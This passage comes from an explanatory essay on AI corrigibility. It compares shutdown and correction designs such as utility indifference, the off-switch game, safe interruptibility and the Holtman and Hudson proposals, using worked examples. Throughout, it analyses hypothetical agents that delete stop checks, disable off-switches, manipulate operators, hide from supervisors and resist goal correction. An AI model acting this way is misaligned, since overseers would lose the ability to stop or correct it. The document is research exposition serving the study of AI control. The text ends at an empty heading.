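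Indifference also solves the first section's version of the job-queue problem. With the correction, keeping the stop check is worth 1,000 finished jobs whatever the chance of being stopped. Deleting the check takes effort equivalent to five jobs, so that option is worth 995, and the agent leaves the check alone.

### Why an indifferent agent drops the switch

But indifference also removes the agent's reason to keep the check. Suppose the agent is rewriting its program anyway, and a version without the check would finish 1,001 jobs in the time a version with it finishes 1,000. Let $U_S$ be 100 if the program halts on "stop" and 0 if it carries on.

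| | Keeps the check | Drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody sends "stop" | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| $U_S$ if somebody does | 100 | 0 |
| Correction $f$ | 900 | 1,001 |
| Total if somebody sends "stop" | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Dropping the check is worth one more job to the agent whether or not anyone sends "stop". Raising the reward for halting from 100 to a million wouldn't help, because the correction would cancel the increase. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an indifferent agent prefers whichever first action has the higher $U_N$ when no one presses the shutdown button, however small the advantage and however badly $U_S$ rates the action. In their example, an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button.

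Like the score-driven search in the opening example, this agent deletes the check only to save time, and not to avoid being stopped.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the 2015 researchers, raised this objection against Armstrong's original proposal, according to Arbital. Their argument starts from the fact that the correction contains the value of shutdown with a minus sign. Over a series of decisions, designers have two options, and both cause trouble:

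- They can let the agent judge the future by today's correction. Suppose that is 900, and the remaining work later becomes worth 2,000. By today's correction, a later shutdown would be worth only 1,000, so today's agent has reason to make its successor resist. It doesn't approve of a successor that would update the correction and remain indifferent.
- They can build the updates into the goal, so that the agent anticipates every later correction. Any damage to its ability to shut down then earns an equal increase in the correction, as in the table. A self-modifying agent loses nothing by removing its shutdown function.

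Soares and colleagues differ from Armstrong on how widely the problem applies. They present their formula as a variation on his, and they say his version, described in a paper for the same 2015 workshop, avoids this failure but would still lead an agent to take bad gambles. In that paper, however, Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. He also mentions the objection that the agent may neglect the machinery for updating its values, or build subagents without it. He thinks a small change might solve this but doesn't specify one, and he recommends combining indifference with more active measures. He still sees value in an AI that has no motive to attack its off-switch, even if it also has no motive to maintain it.

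Armstrong's 2010 report already considered self-improvement. It treats the correction as a filter $F$ that turns $u$ into $v$. Applying the filter again changes nothing, so $F(v) = v$, and every utility function with this property is indifferent to the random event. Armstrong hoped that an AI would replace one such function only with another, and that people could check this if the filter was simple and stored in one place. He warned that the AI might not do so, for instance if another agent threatened to destroy AIs that used the filter. Even if every successor kept the filter, this would preserve only indifference to the signal, so the AI could still remove the wire that carries the signal.

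### Using the button to avoid bad news

The correction used by Soares and colleagues can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm shuts it down. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

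An agent that couldn't reach its shutdown button might respond to bad news by doing harm so that its operators would press it. If operators tend to shut the agent down after events that it values highly, it also has a reason to change the operators so that they stop doing so, even though it was supposed to be indifferent to the button.

Armstrong's 2010 formula avoids the coin problem because it calculates a separate correction for each history. Once the coin has landed tails, the correction uses only futures in which it landed tails, so pressing the button gains the agent nothing.

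### Attempts at a repair

Designers could penalize an agent for removing its shutdown function or for building other agents without one. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory, because the agent still has a reason to remove the function and will search for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, it could leave the stop check in place but move the stop file to a folder that the operators can't write to. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a system that never searches for ways to remove the function.

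Another proposal described by Arbital gives the two cases fixed weights, such as 75% for no press and 25% for a press, whatever the real chance of a press is. In the job-queue example, keeping the check is then worth 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 100 = 775, and dropping it is worth about 751, so the agent keeps it. But the agent can still use the trick with the coin. If an asteroid is likely to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Then no future without a press contains an impact, and the agent acts as if it had made the impact less likely.

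Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed evaluating each case as if someone had set the button by hand. This is the "do" operation that Carey and Everitt use to define obedience. Setting the button by hand doesn't move the asteroid, so the agent gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid. Carey and Everitt call the later version of this idea causal indifference, and report that it gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building subagents that can't be corrected.

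This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the switch survives self-modification. With the weights above, an agent would still drop its stop check if that let it finish more than about 33 extra jobs. Designers could raise the reward for halting, but a large enough project could still give the agent a reason to remove the check.

Causal indifference also protects only the half of the channel that carries commands to the agent. Carey and Everitt note that it gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly. The agent considers what happens whether or not the button is pressed, but not whether the operators know enough to make the right choice. Its reports could deteriorate while it continued to obey every command.

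Setting the button by hand also ignores the reasons people press it. If operators press it only during a fire, an agent that imagines a press at an arbitrary moment would prepare mainly for a shutdown in a building that isn't on fire. Arbital's article suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual situation almost no weight. In 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that made a system accept corrective instructions in all plausible toy examples. Koen Holtman has also built on indifference in his designs.

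A commenter on the Arbital article questioned the whole approach of indifference. The commenter argued that corrigibility was originally studied because an agent should recognise that it might be mistaken, and that indifference treats the symptoms of failing to do so. The commenter expected that an agent could handle the switch properly if it either reasoned well about uncertain values or adopted its users' preferences about shutdown and self-modification. Both routes require solving much of the rest of the control problem first.

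### Which agents change their own goals

The agents so far have changed their code to serve a fixed goal. An agent that can edit everything can also edit the goal, and whether it has reason to depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then.
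- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and takes into account that a modified version will act differently.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Suppose it expects to win 60 of the next 100 games if it keeps its current goal, but would win only 5 after the replacement because it would stop trying.

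| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. In the worst case, it then aims only to survive so that it keeps getting a perfect score, and it may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might replace its goal or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions for that goal. It can still make changes that leave its behaviour equally good, such as speeding up its code.

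This theorem limits Omohundro's goal-preservation argument to agents that foresee the effects of their modifications and judge them by their present goal. Whether such an agent keeps the channel depends on its original goal. If that goal properly rewarded obeying the operators, a realistic agent would preserve that obedience through any number of rewrites. If the goal doesn't mention the operators, deleting the stop check counts as harmless under the theorem, which defines harm only in terms of the original goal.

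Some researchers have deliberately used ignorance, designing agents to behave as if shutdown or modification were certain not to happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that this is in a certain sense equivalent to indifference. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, has this property because it values each situation by the best next situation within reach, so being interrupted doesn't teach it that the situation was bad. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that operators can therefore interrupt such a learner without teaching it to avoid interruptions. But their result assumes that the agent can't modify itself, and according to Arbital, a more general system probably wouldn't ignore interruptions in this way.

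Goal preservation also depends on the agent choosing well every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that may make slightly worse choices than the best available. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step and values each step at 99% of the one before, so that the most it can expect is 100. If its choices can fall short by up to 0.01, the value it may have lost by step $t$ is, up to a constant factor,

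$$\min\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99^{\,t-1}},\; 100\right)$$

The loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and total after about 920. A total loss 920 steps from now counts as only about 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a rewrite that leads to it. An agent that always chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal or a slightly wrong picture of the world doesn't deteriorate this way.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way, and they see the result as a reason for more research on correction. An agent whose goal included obeying its operators could lose that part of the goal through the same small errors.

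### Protecting a mistaken goal

A realistic agent protects its goal even when the goal is wrong. Suppose the chess agent's operators realise that they should have asked it to teach its opponents. If they corrected its goal, it would win 20 games instead of 60, which is worse by its present goal. The agent might understand that its operators made a mistake, but its goal is still to win games, not to do what they intended. Everitt and colleagues expect such an agent to resist the correction. This follows from how it evaluates the future, but they don't prove it, because only the agent can change its goal in their model.

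Armstrong extended indifference to cover such corrections. When the agent's goal changes from $u$ to $v$, its new utility function is

$$v - E(v \mid \text{the change happens}) + E(u \mid \text{the change fails})$$

If the chess agent expects 60 wins without the change and 30 successful lessons with it, the new function is the number of lessons, minus 30, plus 60. The agent then expects a value of 60 with or without the change, so it has no reason to block or cause it. This indifference applies only to changes requested in the way its designers specified, so the agent can still resist a stranger who tries to change its goal.

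Before the change, however, an indifferent agent gives no weight to anything it will value afterwards. It would delete all its teaching material to win one more game, even though it knew that it would soon have to teach. Armstrong points out that indifference requires this. The agent would just as readily sacrifice the machinery that receives corrections. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later set out three aims for such methods: rewards that depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, behaviour that treats an event as impossible, and a smooth change from one reward function to another. None of these requires the agent to keep its correction machinery working.

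Designers could instead leave the agent unsure of its goal and let it ask its programmers. Armstrong shows how this can fail with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks each is 50% likely to be what it should value. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and considers both answers equally likely, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But suppose it can predict that its programmers will say "cake". Asking then has an expected utility of only 1, so the agent leaves the channel intact but avoids using it, and causes the deaths.

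To prevent this, Armstrong requires that the agent's actions can't change the weight it expects to give each goal later, whatever facts it takes into account. An agent that could predict the answer "cake" would then already value only cake, and would gain nothing by not asking. Armstrong didn't know how to design such an agent, and thought the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

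## What off-switch proposals assume about the channel

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to attack its off-switch but gives it no reason to maintain the switch. Another proposal for agents that accept shutdown does give the agent a reason to keep the switch, at least while it still has something to learn from its operators. Others describe how an agent behaves as long as the switch works, but don't address how to ensure that the switch survives the agent's next self-modification.

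### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to make the switch useful to the agent itself. In their model, a robot's goal is to maximise a human's utility, but the robot doesn't know exactly what the human values. It is considering one action, and it has three options:

- take the action at once, bypassing the switch;
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off;
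- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the human never makes a mistake, waiting for the human's decision allows every good action and prevents every bad one, so the robot can't do better by bypassing the switch. A press matters to the robot because it is evidence of what the human wants. If lightning operated the switch, a press would not be evidence of this, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place.

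Real operators do make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e$$

and acting at once is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The robot prefers waiting to acting only if $e$ is below $1 - p$.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
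|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |

The human is equally reliable in every row, and only the robot's knowledge changes. By the last row, the robot estimates that the human's veto does more harm than good. An agent that learns more can therefore lose its reason to keep the channel. If the robot had instead learned that the action was probably bad, with $p$ at 5%, it would have switched itself off without asking. That is harmless here, but the human's message would make no difference in that case either.

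Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

where $\dot\pi$ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its worth, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero. With a fallible human, what remains is the second term, the expected loss from vetoes that have nothing to do with the action's worth.

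In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A human who errs 10% of the time when the stake is 1 errs only 0.14% of the time when the stake is 3, so the robot would keep waiting until it was about 99.86% sure. This would preserve the switch longest in high-stakes decisions, where it matters most. But these decisions are often also hard to understand, and an operator may err more often when asked to approve a plan too complicated to follow.

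The game also assumes that waiting doesn't lower the robot's payoff. If waiting lowers it by 0.001, the robot has no reason to ask even a perfect human once it is more than 99.9% sure that its action is good. The stop check in the job queue reduced output by about that much, one job in a thousand.

The off-switch game has one round and no successors, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that builds a successor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it may have reason to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Suppose the agent is 60% sure an action is good and the human errs 10% of the time, so the agent waits for the human's decision. It could build a successor that studies records of the human's past choices and errs only 5% of the time. If the records favour the action, the successor will be about 97% sure the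 action is good. If they don't, it will be about 93% sure the action is bad. Because the human is right only 90% of the time, asking wouldn't help in either case. The agent therefore has no reason to give its successor an off switch, even though it still needs its own.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this difficulty on Arbital as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers to people only to learn what they want will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from them. If its starting assumptions were wrong, it may still be wrong about what they want when it stops. Its operators might see the mistake and object, but the agent would attribute their objection to human error.

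In an example from Carey and Everitt, an operator has one of three wishes and the agent tries to satisfy the right one. The agent can manipulate the operator in a way that distorts the request, then use its own model of the distortion to work out the original wish. The agent's expected utility is more than 2/3 if the model is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. Shutting down would have given 0, and following the request without manipulating the operator would have given 2/3 whether or not the model was right. The operator's words still affect what the manipulative agent does, but they can't correct it, because the error is in how it interprets them.

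Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the off-switch paper, is a leading advocate of building machines that are uncertain about their goals. Two points in the paper answer part of the objection. First, deferring to a human isn't always good. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off-switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't. Second, a robot can know exactly what a human values and still need the human, who may know a fact the robot lacks. The paper therefore advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

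This works for an agent whose confidence is justified. But suppose the robot puts the chance that an action is good at 95% when it is really 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot trusts its own judgment over its operators', much as it would over the toddler's, so it acts without waiting for them. The average payoff is 0.2, compared with 0.5 if it had waited. The human bears that loss and can't prevent it, because the robot has bypassed the switch.

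Designers could guard against this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the extra uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. If a self-improving agent later worked out how reliable its evidence was, it would also have reason to remove the extra uncertainty.

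A well-calibrated agent has reason to build well-calibrated successors because it expects an overconfident one to do worse, but an agent that is already overconfident can't rely on that comparison. Any change to the code that learns from evidence could make the agent overconfident, and it would then see less reason to consult the people who might notice the error. The argument for uncertainty also assumes an agent that already aims at the human's utility, and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls building one a difficult open problem.

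### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and still shares the robot's goal, but each sees only part of the situation.

The human and the AI can do as well as possible with the AI always waiting if the human sees everything the AI sees, and with the AI never waiting if the AI sees everything the human sees. Even so, telling the human more can make the AI wait less.

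In one example, an AI has to delete files from the human's computer. The operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code for the job is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees only the type of code. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it has a value of 0.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
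| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI to always wait and for the human to allow the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

If the human can now see the full version number but the AI still waits every time, the human allows the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. The average rises further, to 8/6, if the AI runs type A code without asking and waits only when the code is type B. The human knows this plan, so they take a question to mean type B and refuse only on version 1.0, where the code's payoff would be -5. Under this plan, the AI consults the human less than before, even though the human has more information.

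Waiting works as a message in this plan. A separate way to report makes selective waiting unnecessary if the AI can tell the human everything it sees, since always waiting is then again one of the best plans. But improving the AI's reports without making them complete doesn't guarantee that it will have more reason to consult its operators. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding just one to the messages the AI can send changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

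Operators who don't consider what the AI's choice to wait implies can make worse decisions when they know more. An AI that controls what these operators see could therefore have reason to withhold information from them, even if it shares their goal.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They argue that an AI bypassing the switch is worrying even when doing so raises the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about.

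The two extreme cases matter most for a self-modifying agent. A successor with more sensors and better inference may come to know everything its operators know, and so never need to wait for them. If it reported everything it knew to them, waiting would still be among the best plans, but the successor would have no reason to prefer it to acting alone.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) takes a different approach, which depends on how an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The operator wants the robot to go outside, but if the robot counts the interruptions, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay in. Another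 learner might discover that it can disable the shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the robot chose to go back inside. Whether the interruption affects what the robot learns then depends on the update rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the robot's estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and new situation $s'$, it moves the estimate towards a target. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

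$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In Q-learning, $a'$ ranges over all actions available in the new situation, and the rule uses the best of them. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the robot takes next.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, where its best action is to carry in a box, worth 1. Q-learning uses that 1 even if the operator then sends the robot back, so, ignoring the discount, it values going outside at 1 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when the operator sends the robot back, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task, and that a slightly modified Sarsa does too.

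The proof requires the button to fail sometimes, because a robot that people always interrupt in the same place never learns what lies beyond that place. The chance of failure must approach zero, but not too quickly. The proof shows that a failure probability of $c/\log t$ after $t$ steps is sufficient, for a constant $c$ of at most 1. With $c = 1$ and natural logarithms, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, and it would fail less often with a smaller $c$.

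Orseau and Armstrong's proposal defines the chance that a press takes effect as part of the agent. The designers set this chance, and none of the agent's actions can change it. Hudson points out that the method works only if the description of the world leaves out both the agent and its shutdown signals. A self-modifying agent needs both in its description because it acts on its own code.

Like an indifferent agent, a Q-learner that could rewrite itself would have no reason to avoid interruptions or to keep its stop check. It would build whichever successors took the fewest resources to build, whether or not anyone could interrupt them.

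Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to anything that changes an agent's chosen actions before they take effect, such as a safety filter or a damaged motor. Q-learning ignores all such changes. Evolution strategies, which try many versions of an agent and favour those with the highest total reward, can produce agents that hide from a supervisor, disable an off-switch, or have a harmful internal structure that looks harmless to an inspector. Sarsa accounts for interventions in later steps but not in the current one, so the agent has reason to avoid supervised situations but not to disguise its structure. A variant of Sarsa that uses the action the agent would have chosen, instead of the one it took, ignores interventions just as Q-learning does.

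Whether an agent learns to resist being switched off depends on its learning algorithm. An agent that can modify itself can replace the algorithm its designers chose, perhaps only because another one learns faster.

According to Langlois and Everitt, an agent that ignores interruptions by disregarding any difference between the action it chooses and the action that takes place will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself. If such an agent could modify itself, and a bad rewrite left it unable to carry out some of its decisions, including a decision to halt, it wouldn't learn to avoid rewrites like that.

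### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt's proof of good results relies on obedience, vigilance and caution, which they together call shutdown instructability. Their model separates the agent's decision to shut down from the shutdown itself. An agent may decide to shut down but fail to do so because subagents it has already launched keep running. Shutdown includes subagents, so such an agent isn't obedient, even if it responds readily to the order.

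The model contains a single shutdown request, but designers can apply the model at every step and count everything the agent has done so far as its earlier decision. An agent that deletes its stop check at step 50 then fails the standard at step 51, even if nobody sends "stop". If an agent meets the standard at every step, its shutdown channel has survived every rewrite and reaches every subagent.

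The standard is demanding because obedience and vigilance have to hold with certainty. Carey and Everitt prove that if either can fail, then for some wishes the human might have, letting the agent run is worse than shutting it down. A channel that survives each rewrite with 99.9% probability doesn't meet the standard.

The standard describes a good agent but doesn't give any agent a reason to be one, so Carey and Everitt work out what various designs would need to meet it. Utility indifference requires that the agent be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, which assumes that the channel has survived. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient course of action exist. Both designs also need the human to remain vigilant.

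Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the agent maximises its reward but chooses only among policies that satisfy all three properties. It would reject any successor that wouldn't stop on request and any rewrite that broke the channel, however much reward the rewrite would bring. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch.

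Approximations might be enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the operators to keep them vigilant, or penalizing large or irreversible effects as a substitute for caution. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, so designers could impose it by itself. They would still need to define shutdown and give the agent a causal model that predicts whether each successor would stop when told to.

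### Acting as if the length of the run were fixed

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that choose as if they couldn't affect how long they will run. One way to write this is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\ell} w(\ell)\, E[U \mid a, \ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the run and $w(\ell)$ is a weight that stays the same whatever the agent does. The agent compares its options at each length, but it gets no credit for making a longer run more likely.

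Suppose the agent with the job queue finishes 500 jobs by noon and 1,000 by evening, and its operators have a 50% chance of stopping it at noon. It could give up five jobs to block the switch and reduce that chance to 1%.

| | Jobs if the run ends at noon | Jobs if it lasts until evening | Ordinary expected utility | Value with fixed weights of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
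| Block the switch | 495 | 995 | 990 | 745 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch. With fixed weights, blocking it just wastes five jobs.

Hudson objects that the fixed weights can make very unlikely events decisive. For example, the agent could run its machine so hot that it almost always breaks down by noon, after 490 jobs. One time in a million, the machine lasts until evening and finishes 2,000. With fixed weights, this plan is worth 0.5 × 490 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,245, so the agent chooses it and in practice finishes about 490 jobs. According to Hudson, the same flaw can also lead to incorrigible behaviour.

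The proposal could be changed so that the agent ignores any length that its plan makes very unlikely. This would rule out overheating the machine, but it would let the agent influence the weights again. If the agent ignored lengths with less than a 2% chance, blocking the switch would remove the noon stop from the calculation and raise the value of blocking from 745 to 995.

The proposal also gives the agent no reason to keep its stop check if a program without one is faster at every length. The agent's decision rule may be more likely to survive self-modification. If the agent considers turning itself into an ordinary maximiser, it can foresee that the new version would spend five jobs on blocking the switch. Under its present rule that is a loss, so it has a reason to keep that rule.

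How the rule affects successors depends on what counts as the agent's run. Suppose the agent can launch a copy of itself on another server, and the copy keeps working after the operators stop the original at noon. If the run means only the original process, the copy raises the total for a noon stop from 500 jobs to 1,000, and the agent has a strong reason to launch it. If the run includes every successor, launching the copy only lengthens the run, and the agent gets no credit for that. Designers would therefore have to define what counts as a successor before relying on the rule.

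## Designs that make an agent keep the channel and pass it on

Suppose the agent with the job queue can build one of two successors: one that reads the stop file after each job and finishes 1,000 jobs, or one that never reads it and finishes 1,001. An agent that the 2015 correction has made indifferent to shutdown builds the faster one, and so does a learner that ignores interruptions. A design that keeps the channel through self-modification has to make the agent build the slower one, and that successor has to choose the same way when it builds its own successor.

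Koen Holtman, Rubi Hudson and Aran Nayebi have each published a design that they say can meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, including the one about successor agents. Holtman's design relies on the agent's own incentive to protect its utility function. Hudson's penalises building agents that operators can't correct, and Nayebi's requires every new agent to copy the objectives of the agent that launched it.

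### A safety layer in the utility function

Holtman develops his design in the simulated car factory, where the agent gains by lobbying to delay the press of the button that ends petrol car production. One way to stop the lobbying is to change what an electric car is worth to the agent after the press. At values of 1.5 or less, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 or more it lobbied for an earlier one. At exactly 2 it didn't lobby, because ten electric cars after the press were worth as much as ten petrol cars before it.

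People would have to find that value before they started the agent. If they chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby over the choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the correction itself when people press the button. Without lobbying, they press it after 6 of the factory's 25 steps. Ignoring discounting, the other 19 steps would have been worth 380 with petrol cars and are worth 190 with electric ones, so a correction of 190 makes up the difference. The agent's total is then 500 whenever people press the button, so each step of lobbying only lowers the total by 2.

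So far this design is the same as utility indifference, which fails the test. In the job-queue example, the correction rose from 900 to 1,001 when the agent dropped its stop check, so the agent lost nothing by dropping it. If the correction had stayed at 900, then with a 10% chance of a stop message, dropping the check would be worth 0.9 × 1,001 + 0.1 × 900 = 990.9. Keeping it would be worth 1,000, so the agent would keep it. A working correction therefore has to change with the value of the work but not with damage to the shutdown machinery.

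Holtman says his layer, which he builds into the utility function, resolves the failure that Soares and colleagues found. He reports that his agents develop an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. He proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of worlds he calls non-hostile, and that the agents meet the five conditions and a sixth of his own. This result implies that the agent has no reason to prefer the successor that never reads the stop file.

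The incentive may still be weak. In the example with the fixed correction, the agent would drop the check if the chance of a stop message were below about 1%, because the extra job would then be worth more than the expected loss. Holtman also constructs an agent with a stronger incentive to preserve its utility function than the one that emerges by itself, which suggests that the ordinary incentive is not always enough.

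In his model, the agent, its subagents and the people around it are all parts of one physical world. The agent's actions can include commands to any subagent that might exist, so it can build a successor. But the model leaves out changes to the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and a system that can rewrite itself could change that too. The simulated agent is also all-knowing, since it predicts the future by running a copy of the toy world's physics. Unlike a real coding agent, it can't delete a stop check by accident.

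The restriction to non-hostile worlds excludes many cases, since any agent with an internet connection has to deal with attackers. According to Holtman, a hostile world may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. An attacker might, for example, threaten to destroy every agent that keeps the layer, or overwrite the layer directly. Holtman leaves open how to design an agent so that a successful attack removes only some of its safety.

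#### Revising the goal through a terminal

A stop button can only halt an agent, but operators who discover a mistake in the agent's goal usually want to correct it and let the agent continue. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman gives the agent a dedicated input terminal through which its operators can revise the goal as often as they need. Hudson summarises the mechanism as an extra term in the utility function that cancels the expected impact of a goal update, so the agent neither gains nor loses from a revision.

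A channel that lets operators change an agent's goal is more useful than a stop button, but the agent also has more reason to manipulate it. Holtman warns that an agent that learns its goals from human feedback has reason to talk people into amendments that raise its score, and that one amendment can make it less willing to accept the next. He suggests adding his layer to a learning agent as an emergency stop for when the process goes wrong.

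Hudson objects to the 2020 design, much as to safe interruptibility, because it needs a description of the world without the agent or its shutdown signals. This objection seems harder to apply to the earlier model, which puts the agent inside the world. Holtman himself mentions a follow-up paper in which an agent provably meets all the listed conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

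### A free option to refuse

Hudson's design gives the agent exactly what operators would seem to want to withhold, a way to refuse them at no cost. Hudson counts any change of goal as an update, with shutdown as one case. In an accompanying post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson calls an update proper if operators request it through a channel they have designated. The design works as follows:

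1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any proper update that arrives.
2. A predictor estimates what the action would be worth by the original goal if the agent rejected updates.
3. The agent gets that estimate as its reward, whether it accepts or rejects.
4. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
5. It gets the whole reward as soon as it has chosen, before it acts, and gives no weight to later rewards.

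In symbols, the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them, $Q(s,a_0)$ is the predicted value of the action with rejection, and $\mathbb{1}[i=1]$ equals 1 when the agent accepts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10, but its operators will probably shut it down before it finishes, so its expected value is 2 if it accepts that risk. It can instead unplug the line that carries their messages, which would subtract 1 from the value it gets.

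| Choice | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Act and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Act and accept updates | 2 | 10 + δ |
| Unplug the line and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the line and accept updates | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, refusing without penalty scores 10 and unplugging the line scores 9. The transformation gives the highest score, 10 + δ, to acting and accepting, so the agent does its work and lets the operators stop it.

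The agent earns the bonus δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not a request comes, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke an update. It also gains nothing from an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because it values each action as if it would ignore the press.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for nearly any original goal. The main exception is a goal that directly values which goal the agent has. Until the first proper update request, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal. This performance result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson expects real violations of that assumption to help, since people are likely to cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct. Hudson also proves that the agent has no reason to change its own goal to get a higher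 score, because the agent has already received its reward by the time any change takes effect.

In Hudson's post, some refusals must succeed during training, because otherwise the predictor has nothing to learn from. The chance of success falls over time. Operators can compensate for successful refusals by repeating an important message. If each refusal has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, three copies of a message will all fail about once in 8,000 attempts.

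### Where the transformation loses the channel

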